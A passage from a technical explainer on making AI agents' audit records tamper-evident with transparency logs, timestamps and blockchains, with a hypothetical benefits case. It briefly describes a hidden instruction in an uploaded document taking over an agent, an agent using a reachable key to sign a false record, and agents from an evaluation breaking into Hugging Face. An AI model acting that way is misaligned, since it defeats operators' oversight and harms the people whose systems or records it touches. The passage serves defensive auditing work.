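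Sigstore also lets organisations run Rekor themselves, which may be sensible for a company that signs software for its own staff. But if the office ran its own Rekor, it would again control every copy of the hashes, and the claimant would need witnesses to rule out a second version of the whole log.

### Every record, every run or every hour

An operator must also decide how much to put behind each log entry. Take an agency whose agents write 100,000 records a day, in runs of eight like the rent case:

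| Unit anchored | Log entries a day | Hashes linking a record to its entry | Wait before anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 100,000 | 0 | Seconds |
| Every run | 12,500 | 3 | Until the run ends |
| Every hour | 24 | At most 13 | Up to an hour |

In the hourly scheme, each batch holds 100,000 ÷ 24, or about 4,167 records. The agency builds a Merkle tree over them and registers only its root. Because 4,167 lies just above 2¹² = 4,096, the first 4,096 records need 13 hashes each to reach the root, and the last 71 need at most 8. Thirteen hashes take up 416 bytes. The log's own inclusion proof then leads from the batch root to the checkpoint. In a log of a billion entries it adds up to 30 hashes, so a record needs at most

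13 + 30 = 43 hashes, or 43 × 32 = 1,376 bytes.

The agency thus cuts its log entries from 100,000 to 24 for less than half a kilobyte of extra proof per record.

Anchoring every record is demanding mainly because of the steps surrounding the hash. In Sigstore's usual procedure each signature has its own key and certificate, so the agency would request 100,000 certificates a day from a free service meant for software. Rekor version 2 also takes a few seconds to answer because it batches requests, and Oversight reports a minimum timeout of 20 seconds for writes. An agent that waited for each answer would spend most of its time waiting. If it also refused to act without one, it would stop whenever Rekor was down. Sigstore's *Rekor* gives an availability target of 99.5 per cent, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. The harness therefore needs a queue of hashes it has not yet anchored,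 and someone has to notice if the queue stalls.

With hourly batches, the agency needs up to 13 hashes that depend on other people's records to prove that r3 was in its batch. It can delete those records when the law requires, but it must keep their hashes, or it can no longer prove that r3 was included. Anchoring by run avoids this requirement, since the eight records of a run are enough to recompute its root.

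In the rent case, all three schemes would expose an edit made in May to a record from March. An hour's delay matters more if an operator might notice a bad decision within minutes and rewrite the record before anchoring it. A reasonable compromise is to anchor a run immediately when it stops a payment or does something else hard to undo, and leave the rest to the hourly batch.

### How a SCITT service registers a statement

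Rekor accepts any correctly signed hash, whatever the hash represents. An operator may want a log that accepts only statements that meet a policy. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general design for such logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) likens registration to notarisation, because the service confirms that a statement meets the policy before recording it. The IETF published the design in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a proposed standard. Its examples come from software supply chains, but a statement can contain any information its issuer wants to publish about a subject.

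The issuer, here the benefits office, first produces a signed statement. Its header identifies the issuer and the subject, and the signature covers both the header and the content. If the content is too large or too sensitive to send, the office can put a hash of it in the statement instead.

The office then submits the signed statement to a transparency service, SCITT's term for the party that runs the log. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of conditions that statements must meet. A policy might admit only certain issuers, or require a case number in the header. The service must enter the policy in its own log, apply the latest version, and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. If an auditor does repeat them, the service cannot waive a rule for a favoured customer unnoticed.

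The service registers the statement and returns a log receipt containing an inclusion proof and the service's signature. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The RFC's example receipt, for entry 7 in a log of size 8, contains three hashes, the same number r7 would need in a log that held only the eight records. The office attaches the receipt to the signed statement to form a transparent statement. It can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts, so a claimant who distrusts one service can rely on another.

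The RFC states that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer", so registration does not show that the statement is accurate. An issuer may make a false statement by mistake or on purpose, and may later register another that supersedes it. Statements may also appear in the log in a different order from the one in which the issuer made them, unless the registration policy guarantees the order. Issuers may also submit some of their statements and withhold others. The RFC advises rejecting any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service. A claimant can follow that advice when the office produces an unregistered record, but it does not help if the office withholds the record entirely.

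RFC 9943 requires a SCITT log to be append-only and to show everyone with access the same sequence, but it does not prescribe how. Services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. If a service does not offer consistency proofs, a claimant who wants to know whether existing entries have changed since March would need an auditor who can replay the log's contents, and the operator may limit who has access. A service whose signing key has been stolen can also roll its log back to before the theft and issue new receipts, which causes problems for anyone who registered evidence in between. Receipts from two services that comply with RFC 9943 can therefore give a claimant quite different protection.

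### Profiles for AI agents

RFC 9943 does not specify what an agent's record should contain, and many people have proposed ways to fill that gap. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related individual drafts. Fifteen had "agent" in the title, including one that was only a notice that its author had abandoned the proposal. The working group had adopted none of the 39, and its own remaining documents covered receipt formats and the interface to the log. For now, a vendor that advertises compliance with a SCITT profile for agents is therefore following an individual draft.

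*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) is one of the more detailed proposals. In the April version, revised in October, the operator is the issuer, and an independent "evidence custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour runs the transparency service. That version lists auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties as readers. It does not list people affected by the decision, though the format would not prevent them from checking a receipt.

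The operator must make exactly one record for each "material action", such as transferring money, reading regulated data or making a decision that materially affects somebody's rights or interests. The rent case might then have three records instead of eight: the query to the income register, the finding that the claimant earned too much, and the stopped payment. Each record contains hashes of what the agent received and produced and of each tool call's input and output, and can also include a hash of the model's reasoning. The records would contain a hash of the register's reply but not the figure of 1,900 euros itself, so the office would still have to keep and disclose the reply.

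The header of each record contains a sequence number, starting at zero, and a chain hash:

content hash = SHA-256(record)
chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent ID)

The first record uses 32 zero bytes in place of the previous chain hash. Since the values are in the header, the custodian can check the chain without reading the record's contents, and it must confirm that each new record continues the chain before admitting it. Rekor does not check whether the hashes it receives form a chain. However, a chain can grow only one record at a time, because the harness must sign each record before it can finish the next. An operator running many copies of an agent would have to make them take turns adding records or give them separate chains.

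Emirdag argues that SCITT guarantees nobody can show two readers different versions of the same chain. This protects against a dishonest log if the service really prevents split views. An operator can still get around the guarantee by preparing two chains from the start.

### Two rival chains anchored in advance

Suppose the harness writes two sets of records for the same run on 3 March. Set A accurately shows that the register returned 1,400 euros and the agent misapplied the rule. Set B falsely shows that the register returned 1,900 euros, which makes the decision look correct. The harness signs and anchors both within a minute. When the claimant appeals, the office discloses set B with its bundle, and all six of the lawyer's checks pass. If an internal auditor later asks how often the agent makes mistakes, the office can still produce set A.

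The log has worked correctly. It registered two different hashes with valid signatures, and no one can tell from the hashes alone that the entries concern the same run. Everyone sees the same log, so there is no split view, and witnesses would countersign its checkpoints. A SCITT service might also register both, because the RFC allows an issuer to register amended statements about the same subject and different issuers to register conflicting ones.

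The office has to guess in March what it will want in May, but the software can make these guesses automatically. For instance, whenever it stops a payment, it could also prepare a version of the run with income above the limit. Hourly batches make this even easier, because the office could include ten versions of the run among the thousands of records in a batch, and the log would still show one entry for that hour.

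To make a rival chain detectable, the office has to commit to one signing identity and one log for the agent's records before the agent starts work. The lawyer can then reject records anchored under another identity or in another log. In Emirdag's profile, this commitment should also cover the agent ID. Otherwise the operator, who assigns the ID, could open a second chain under a second ID, and the custodian would find both chains continuous.

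Each anchor should also contain the hash of the previous one, so that the anchors under that identity form a single chain. Two anchors with the same predecessor then prove that the office kept two histories. In Emirdag's profile, the custodian sees these links and must refuse the second branch. Rekor records the hash of the small file that contains each link, not the file itself, so an outsider can follow the links only if the office publishes those files.

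Even without those files, a monitor can count the entries logged under an office's identity. An office that anchors hourly should produce 24 a day, so a twenty-fifth needs an explanation. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* describes work to make rekor-monitor ready for this kind of monitoring, including support for Rekor v2 and a ready-made workflow that anyone with a GitHub repository can run. The program's main users are software maintainers checking whether a thief has signed something in their name. When a decision is contested, the office itself is under suspicion, so an ombudsman or a claimants' association would have to run the monitor.

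Counting entries does not reveal rival versions of a run inside one batch. The office could guard against these by using the run's number to set its position in the batch's tree. An inclusion proof fixes a leaf's position, so only one version of the run could then pass the check. The office must not be able to choose the number afterwards, so it could use a number such as a reference printed on the decision letter. Printing R8 itself in the letter of 3 March would be better, because the claimant would hold the fingerprint of one version from the first day. Set B would then be useless unless the office had already chosen it when it sent the letter.

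Without a commitment of this kind, a valid bundle shows that the office had these records in March, but the office may also have had others.

### When the verifier skips a check

Cosign failed in some circumstances to enforce the sixth check on the lawyer's list, comparing the log entry with the bundle's other contents. MITRE's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026), the public record of the flaw CVE-2026-22703, describes how someone could craft a bundle whose Rekor entry had nothing to do with the signed file. Cosign confirmed that the entry came from Rekor, but it could accept the bundle even if the entry did not match the file's hash, the signature or the public key. Sigstore fixed the flaw in Cosign 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, and the record, published on 10 January 2026, lists no known attacks.

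GitHub, which assigned the flaw its number, rates its severity as medium. To exploit it, an attacker first needs control of the victim's identity or signing key, which for a software company means the attacker has already broken in. An agent's operator has its own key from the start, so audit records lack the main obstacle to exploiting the flaw.

Suppose the office signs with a long-lived key instead of using Fulcio's certificates. On 20 May it changes r3, recomputes R8 and signs the new root. It then takes any genuine Rekor entry from 3 March, perhaps one for a stranger's software package, and puts it in the bundle. A vulnerable version of Cosign could report to a lawyer that verification had succeeded, although the log had never received the altered root. If the lawyer also took the date from that entry, the altered root would appear to date from 3 March, eleven weeks before it was signed.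 With Fulcio's certificates, the office would have had to plan ahead by keeping the private key that Cosign normally discards, and to find a Rekor entry from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. In either case, a timestamp on the new signature from a separate authority would have exposed the forgery, provided that the lawyer's program required one.

A flaw in sigstore-js, Sigstore's JavaScript library, affected the fourth check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55171 · Npm · @Sigstore/Verify* (2026) describes how, with one older bundle format, the library could take the time from a log entry even though no signature or proof covered that time. Whoever supplied the bundle could therefore choose the time and make an expired certificate appear valid.

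In both cases the log and its mathematics were sound, and anyone who had compared the values by hand would have seen the problem. Because a bundle can be checked again at any time, a corrected program can catch a forgery that an older one accepted. An expert who reports that an agent's records are anchored should therefore name the program and version, and preferably repeat the verification with a second, independently written program. The expert should also report each check separately, because the word "verified" alone does not show which checks the program made. RFC 9943 allows a reader to verify a single receipt and skip the issuer's signature, and it suggests that software may report the individual results instead of one yes or no.

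## What an anchor shows about time and authorship

When the office's bundle passes every check, the claimant's lawyer knows that the eight records existed on 3 March and that somebody signed their root hash under the office's identity. Neither fact establishes when the agent acted or who made the signature.

### No later than

Nobody can compute the hash of a record before the record exists. If a timestamp authority signs R8 at 11:00:20 on 3 March, the eight records existed in their exact present wording by then. The timestamp doesn't show whether the harness wrote them a second earlier or a year earlier.

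thezvi's December 2026 timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* includes a small public example. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a blockchain entrepreneur, claimed to have been briefed on an unpublished paper from the AI company Anthropic and posted a hash of its title. Somebody reversed the hash the next morning, and Anthropic announced the paper that evening. Hoskinson's post proves that somebody had the title by 29 November, but not when they got it or that he had it himself, since anyone can pass on a hash without having seen the text it was made from.

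The harness supplies the times inside the records, and an anchor does not verify them. Suppose r6 puts the official's approval at 10:04:40 and r7 puts the stopped payment at 10:04:50. If the harness actually wrote r6 at 10:45, after a supervisor asked who had approved the case, the anchor at 11:00:20 would be just as valid. An anchor can show that a recorded time is false only if that time is later than the anchor, so it cannot reveal backdating. An office that wants to prove that approval came first should anchor r6 on its own and let the agent stop the payment only after the log receipt arrives. The lawyer can then compare the receipt's time with the payment system's own record of when the payment stopped.

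The harness can also show the earliest time the chain could have been computed by copying something unpredictable into r0, such as the newest checkpoint of a busy public log. Nobody could have known the checkpoint's root hash in advance, so the harness must have computed the chain from r0 to r7 after the log published it. If the checkpoint is from 10:04 and the anchor is from 11:00:20, the harness computed the chain in the 56 minutes between them, though the events it describes could be older.

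### The unprotected interval

After the harness writes a record, the office can rewrite it without leaving a trace until an outside party commits to its hash. If the record is written at time w and anchored at time a, this unprotected interval is a − w.

Suppose the harness wrote r3 at 10:04:10 and r7 at 10:04:50. The hourly batch closed at 11:00:00, and the timestamp came 20 seconds later. The interval for r3 was

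11:00:20 − 10:04:10 = 56 minutes 10 seconds.

If the harness had anchored the run as soon as it ended, with the same 20-second delay, r3 would have been unprotected for one minute. Under hourly anchoring, if records arrive evenly through the hour, they are unprotected for an average of 30 minutes 20 seconds. Just before each batch closes, all of that hour's records can still be edited.

The lawyer could therefore catch an official who noticed the agent's mistake at 10:30 on 3 March and changed 1,400 to 1,900, but only if the office anchored each run's record separately.

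The interval can grow beyond the schedule. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, agents continue working when the anchoring service is unavailable, so unanchored records accumulate until the connection returns. They also acknowledge that an operator may delay an anchor on purpose, and that only an outside observer who knows the usual timing would notice. The lawyer should therefore ask for the office's anchoring schedule as well as the bundle. If the batch normally closes on the hour but this time did not reach the log until four in the afternoon, the delay needs explaining.

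### What a signature shows about its author

A valid signature shows that someone able to use a particular private key signed the hash. With a short-lived Fulcio certificate, it shows that someone able to log in under a particular identity signed it. A signer can sign without reading the records, and a program that signs them usually hasn't read them in the sense a lawyer would mean.

Anyone who copies the office's long-lived key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the office's own. Short-lived keys are hardly worth stealing, but an attacker who takes over the harness's workload identity can get new certificates for as long as the access lasts. The extra certificates will appear in Fulcio's public log, where the office can find them if it checks.

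Sharing a key weakens the evidence of who signed a record, even if nobody steals the key. If the office runs twelve copies of the agent under one identity, the signature on R8 shows only that one of the twelve, or some other program with the same access, signed it. The records may give an agent number, but the signer wrote that number, so it doesn't prove which copy signed. If a claimant's uploaded document contains hidden instructions that take over one copy, the office has to doubt everything all twelve signed from then on.

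It is worse still if an agent can reach its own signing key. Many agents can run commands and read files, so an agent following a hidden instruction could use a key in a readable file to sign a record of a register query it never made. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes how Pipelock, a signing tool for agents, ranks the possible arrangements, with signing inside the agent's own process as the weakest. Pipelock currently ships a signer that runs as a separate program beside the agent, under the operator's control, and plans one run by an independent third party. Moving the key to a separate program keeps it from the agent, but the office can still use it to sign anything.

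### Revoked keys and the log's clock

When an organisation discovers that a signing key has been stolen, it revokes the key, telling verifiers to stop accepting it. Rejecting every signature the key ever made would discard years of good evidence. Accepting signatures dated before the revocation is unsafe if the signer supplies the date, because a thief can backdate a signature.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service an agent calls signs a receipt, which is its own account of the call. A public table lists each revoked key with its revocation time. A verifier accepts a receipt signed with a revoked key if a transparency log added it before the revocation time, and rejects it if the log added it at or after that time.

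Suppose a thief copies the benefits office's key on 10 March and the office revokes it on 17 March. Everything the office anchored on 3 March stays valid. A forgery logged on 20 March fails, whatever date it contains. But a forgery logged on 14 March passes, and Figuera acknowledges this gap between theft and revocation. The lawyer can narrow it by comparing the date in a record with the date it was logged. If the office anchors every hour, a record dated 3 March but logged eleven days later is suspicious.

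Backdating the revocation to 10 March would close the gap, but it would also let a dishonest operator disown records that had become embarrassing. On 20 May, for example, the office could announce that somebody had stolen its key on 1 March. The office should therefore anchor the revocation notice too, so that everyone can see when it made the notice as well as the date it claims for the theft.

Figuera believes that tying revocation to the log's time is new among transparency logs and agent receipts, but the underlying idea of using the log's time to decide whether a key was valid is not new. Sigstore's *First release of Timestamp Authority 0.1.0* explains that Sigstore was already checking its short-lived certificates for expiry against the time an entry joined Rekor.

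The rule also depends on the log having a trustworthy clock, and Sello's reference log is Rekor. Rekor v1 stores the time outside the Merkle tree, so the rule works against a thief unless the log's operator is helping them. Rekor v2 does not issue timestamps.

A separate timestamp on the signature is a slightly weaker substitute because it shows only that the signature existed before the revocation, not that the log contained it by then. A thief could sign a forgery on 14 March, have the signature timestamped the same day, and log it in May. Figuera's rule would reject the forgery because the log added it after 17 March, but a rule based on the timestamp alone would accept it.

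Witnesses offer a better replacement. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a witness signs each checkpoint together with a time, stating that, as of that time, the checkpoint was the largest consistent one the witness had seen from that log. An inclusion proof to such a checkpoint shows that the log had the entry by then. Some witnesses may lie about the time. If at most f of them are dishonest, the lawyer should sort the times from earliest to latest and use the one in position f + 1, which is the third-earliest when f is two. At least one of the first f + 1 witnesses is honest, and it had seen the checkpoint by the chosen time. The method needs enough honest witnesses in service with accurate clocks.

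This evidence can fail if the software that checks it accepts a time that nobody signed. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 1923* (2026) describes such a flaw in versions of Sigstore's Python library before 3.6.0. Those versions checked the log's time if the bundle contained a signed source for it, and otherwise accepted the time without checking. Sigstore's JavaScript library had a similar flaw.

### Timestamp authorities, logs and blockchains

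A timestamp authority that follows the standard RFC 3161 receives a hash and returns a signed statement of the hash and the current time. Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature instead of the file. The timestamp then shows that the office had signed the records by that time, not just that they existed. Anyone can run an authority, including the benefits office, so the lawyer has to decide which ones to accept. An authority can also backdate a statement without contradicting anything it has published, because RFC 3161 doesn't require it to link one timestamp to the next. Getting timestamps from two unrelated authorities takes little effort and helps guard against this.

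A transparency log is better evidence of the order of its entries than of when they were added. Its timestamps may be wrong or deliberately falsified, but a false date still has to be consistent with the neighbouring entries. If an outsider saved a checkpoint in April showing 4.9 million entries, entry number 5 million cannot have been in the log in March.

On a public blockchain, many computers hold copies of the same sequence of blocks, and each block carries a time. Changing an old entry would mean replacing blocks that strangers already have. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their Agent Flight Recorder on this property. The recorder chains an agent's events, groups them into batches called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree over each. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, the value that goes on the blockchain is

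Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

with 32 zero bytes in place of the missing predecessor for the first epoch. A missing epoch therefore breaks the sequence. A small program on the blockchain, known as a contract, stores Rₜ, a hash of the previous root, the epoch number, the sender's address and the block's time. The events themselves stay with the operator, encrypted if it chooses.

The researchers sent 100 anchors to a test network and measured the computing work each one used. They then projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, both on Ethereum itself and on a "layer 2", a cheaper chain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They assumed one event per second and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency:

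| Events per anchor | Unprotected interval, at most | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At these prices, an agency that anchored 24 times a day would pay about $165 a day on Ethereum, or less than six cents a day on a layer 2. Fees fluctuate widely, but on a layer 2 the cost is little reason to avoid short intervals.

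The team also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Plain logs and structured logs without hashes showed no sign of the tampering. A hash chain exposed nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only those to the final event, because no event follows it. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. Only the anchored version exposed a fork, in which a second recorder produced a different but internally valid history.

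These rates depend on how the tests were set up. A chain catches nine edits in ten only if the editor doesn't recompute the later hashes, which an operator would do. The Merkle result likewise assumes that the tamperer can't replace the stored tree. The fork test most closely resembles a dispute with an operator, but the researchers anchored the genuine history first and compared the false one against it. An operator that anchored only the false history would have passed.

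### Whether a neutral verifier needs a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways of protecting a log, and conclude that only a blockchain lets a neutral third party verify records without the disputing parties having agreed on an intermediary beforehand:

| Mechanism | What the verifier relies on | What the parties must agree on | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | None |
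| Signed digest | The signing key | The signer's key infrastructure | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | The log | Low |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's operator | The authority | Low |
| Blockchain | The chain staying available | Nothing | Medium |

The entry for transparency logs describes a log without witnesses. If the claimant's policy requires k of n witnesses, with 2k > n + f, the log's operator can't show the lawyer a private history. Anyone who has the records and the proof can then check them, as with a blockchain.

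"Nothing" also understates what blockchains require. According to the paper itself, a verifier must know the operator's contract and sender address, which the operator has to publish separately, for instance in a signed statement. The verifier must also accept the particular chain. Many layer 2 chains rely on a single party to order transactions, although users can bypass it if it refuses them. A claimant who learns of the agent in May has not agreed to any of this, nor to a log and its witnesses. In both cases, the anchor's value depends on whether the office chose in March something that a sceptical stranger would accept in May.

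The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the team tested only five versions of its own recorder. None used a transparency log or a timestamp authority, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work. They accept that either may be cheaper and simpler when the parties agree on an auditor.

The remaining advantage is practical. A large blockchain already has many participants whom neither side picked, while somebody has to choose a log's witnesses, and few were in full service by late 2026. The contract also ties each epoch number to one sender. If the office submits two roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence against the office. Rekor has no such rule. An office in 2026 could have guarded against the shortage of witnesses cheaply by adding a layer 2 anchor to an ordinary log entry.

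### How proof ages

If the rent case reaches a higher court in 2030, the frozen log that registered R8 may no longer be online. NVIDIA reports that Sigstore archives frozen logs as static files, but Sigstore has warned that it will eventually shut down the 2025 log. The bundle can still be checked offline, but if the log disappears, the lawyer can no longer search it for a conflicting version of the run.

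The verifying program also needs a trust root, the list of public keys it accepts for the certificate authority, the log and the timestamp authority. Keys expire, and programs stop accepting them, sometimes abruptly. For example, according to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Chrome will from 15 March 2027 reject website certificates issued under authorities that use P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key, no matter when the certificates were issued. That is sensible for a browser, which only needs to check whether a connection is safe today, but a court deciding whether a signature was good in March 2026 needs the trust root of that time and evidence that the list is genuine. The office should therefore archive the trust root with the bundle.

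Chrome's decision followed a warning about the mathematics of signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

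Outsiders have had to guess what lies behind the US National Security Agency's warning of 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads it as implying that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that at least one widely used public-key system may now be within reach of well-resourced states. In CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi was less worried and saw no sign that the browser makers believed P-256 could be broken in practice today. These guesses matter here because Sello's receipts and many witnesses' cosignatures use Ed25519.

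### Broken signatures and broken hashes

If an attacker can work out a signature scheme's private keys from its public ones, signatures made with that scheme no longer show who signed. In 2030 the attacker could alter r3, build a new tree, and forge the log's signature on a checkpoint, the witnesses' cosignatures and the authority's timestamp, all dated 3 March 2026. These would pass every check. A copy of the genuine root that doesn't depend on a signature would expose the forgery. This could be R8 printed in the decision letter, an old checkpoint in an outsider's archive, or a blockchain entry that thousands of computers hold. The hashes that link the records to that root would remain sound.

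A broken hash function does different damage, depending on the kind of break. If an attacker can find two inputs with the same hash but can't match an existing hash, old anchors remain reliable but new ones don't. An operator could prepare two versions of r3 with the same hash, anchor that hash, and later choose which version to present. If an attacker can match an existing hash, an altered r3 could fit the old root, and even the copy in the claimant's letter would no longer help.

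The December findings probably don't concern hashes. The agencies and companies all recommend replacing public-key algorithms, which would do nothing for a weakened SHA-256.

### Renewing an anchor

An operator can make its proof last longer by anchoring it again under a newer algorithm. To guard against broken signatures, the office hashes the old bundle and its trust root, and has a log or timestamp authority with post-quantum keys sign the result. The new anchor shows that the old bundle existed on the renewal date. If nobody could yet forge the old signatures on that date, the old bundle must be genuine, and it dates R8 to 3 March. The *tlog checkpoint* specification now recommends that logs sign checkpoints with ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum scheme.

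Renewal after a signature break needs only hashes, so an archive could renew an entire log by anchoring its last checkpoint once. Renewal against a weakening hash function takes much more work because it requires the original records, which the log never contained. Before the old function fails, the office would have to run the new one over every record it kept.

A renewal protects the March date only if it happens before anyone can forge the old signatures. Nobody outside a small circle knows when that became possible for the algorithms in question, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and others may have found the same weaknesses. A renewal in December 2026 is still useful because it rules out any forgery made afterwards.

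The replacement, ML-DSA, may also become less secure over time. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate result on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack is far too slow to threaten real keys, but thezvi reports that it reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices. More than twenty cryptographers who reviewed the work encouraged combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For a record that may have to stand for decades, that means renewing it under two unrelated signature schemes.

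An office that expects to lose a dispute has little reason to renew a proof, and without renewal the proof will eventually prove nothing. But anyone with a copy of the bundle can have it timestamped again, so the claimant's lawyer should do so on the day it arrives.

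## What an anchor cannot show about missing records

In one of the five histories, the harness did not record a second query to the income register, which had by then corrected the claimant's earnings to 1,400 euros. If the harness had recorded the query and the reply, they would be r8 and r9, and the claimant would probably win the appeal with them. The office has produced only r0 to r7.

Whether an anchor helps the claimant's lawyer depends on what became of the two records:

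| Fate of r8 and r9 | How it could happen | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The harness does not record repeat queries | Outside the office, for instance at the income register |
| Lost before anchoring | The harness crashed with the records still in memory, or somebody deleted them before the hourly batch closed | Perhaps in a backup |
| Withheld | The office anchored ten records and disclosed eight | In the log, as hashes |
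| Overlooked | The office anchored r8 and r9 in a log the lawyer did not search, or the log's index omits them | In that log |

If the office withheld the records or the lawyer overlooked them, the log contains evidence of the second query, but the lawyer has to find it.

Investigators of real incidents have also had to work with incomplete records. After agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover" from logs on one system, according to its account as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the software developer Brian Kuan says the company reported that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. An incomplete handover need not be deliberate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation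 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside investigators noted that the transcripts OpenAI had given them were incomplete, and OpenAI then invited them back to see a fuller set.

### What an inclusion proof leaves out

Suppose the office anchored all ten records of the run in one tree. The rules split a list of ten after the first eight, so the root is

R10 = H(0x01 ‖ R8 ‖ N89),

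where N89 is the node that covers r8 and r9. To prove that r3 is in this tree, the office supplies a2, N01, N47 and N89. The lawyer works up to R8 as before, combines it with N89, gets R10, and the check passes. The lawyer now has a hash of the two records that would win the appeal, but cannot read them from it.

The office can give an equally valid proof for each of the other seven records it disclosed. Figuera makes the same point about a log that holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten. Each of the ten passes every check, but the checks don't cover the ten that were not returned. An inclusion proof shows that a given record is in the log, so no number of these proofs can show that there are no other records.

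If the bundle required the lawyer to recompute the root from the records, the lawyer would discover that some were missing. The eight records give R8, but the signature is on R10, so the check would fail and the office would have to disclose the whole run or explain why it can't. Inclusion proofs remove that obligation because they are designed to let someone check one record without seeing the rest. But the proof for r3 contains four hashes, and a tree of eight records needs only three, so a lawyer who counts the hashes can tell that the run had at least nine records.

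The extra hashes don't provide this clue in an hourly batch of 4,167 records, because they normally cover other people's cases. An agency that anchors hourly should therefore build a small tree for each run and enter its root and record count as a single leaf of the hourly tree, so that the lawyer can demand exactly that number of records.

### Saving a record before acting on it

Software often holds a record in memory and writes it to disk a little later. If the computer crashes in between, the record is lost and an anchoring program can no longer hash it. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that if a system reports a decision before saving the record, it can't guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash, whatever cryptography it adds afterwards.

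Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each AI request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record is durable, meaning that the operating system has confirmed writing it to storage. In "buffered" mode, the prototype doesn't wait for that confirmation and marks the receipt as not durable. In its two synchronised modes, it waits. Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes, repeating each test of 1,000 requests twenty times:

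| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signed record, fully synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk cuts throughput by a factor of more than 110. Adding threads does not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. A synchronised request takes about 4 milliseconds with one thread and about 32 with eight, while throughput stays near 243 requests per second.

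A limit of 243 records a second would be serious for a busy online service, but not for a benefits agency. The agency's 100,000 daily records would take about seven minutes of writing, spread over the day. The tests ran on a single machine with a simple policy, so another system's figures will differ, but the agency could keep up even at a much slower rate.

The prototype also makes accidental losses visible. If a write fails, it stops instead of skipping to the next sequence number, and on restart it rejects any log with a gap in the numbers. It offers less protection against the operator. Beshane concedes that someone who controls the machine can restore an older valid copy of the whole log, and that an action that bypasses the prototype leaves no record.

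A receipt is more useful if another party keeps it. For example, if the payment system refused to stop a payment until it received a durable receipt for the approval, the office would later have to produce the matching record. It also helps if the harness saves and anchors r8 before it sends the second query, when nobody knows whether the reply will embarrass the office. If someone later removes r9, the remaining records will contain a query without a reply, which the lawyer can ask about.

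### Counts that somebody else holds

A sequence number exposes a record missing from the middle of a run, but not one missing from the end. If the office deletes r8 and r9, the remaining records are numbered 0 to 7 and end in a valid h₇. Dogru (2026) points out in *Disclosure Evidence* that a shortened set of receipts still verifies, and that detecting the missing ones requires a quantity from outside the file.

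Kuan's halo-record, a small open-source tool, supplies such a quantity. It writes each of an agent's actions to a hash-chained file and at intervals sends the number of records and the latest hash to an outside party. In halo-record this party is called a witness, although it only stores the two values and does not cosign a log's checkpoints. If the witness received the count 10 and the hash h₉ at 10:06, the office can't present a file of eight records as the whole run.

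As with an anchor, new records are unprotected until the office sends its next count, so an office that sent one every two days could delete a whole day's records unnoticed. The office also must not run the witness itself. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, which would give customers an outside party, though they would have reason to ask how independent it is.

The project's documentation slightly overstates what these counts prove. *halo-record* correctly explains that an operator with its own chain can delete a bad day's records or never write a record at all, but then presents the witness as the way to prove completeness. A stored count exposes the deletion but not a record that the harness never wrote, because the count never included it. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes signed mandates for agents, likewise claims that an auditor with the log, its checkpoints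 and the public keys can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this is true only of records that had reached a checkpoint.

### Searching for records the office did not mention

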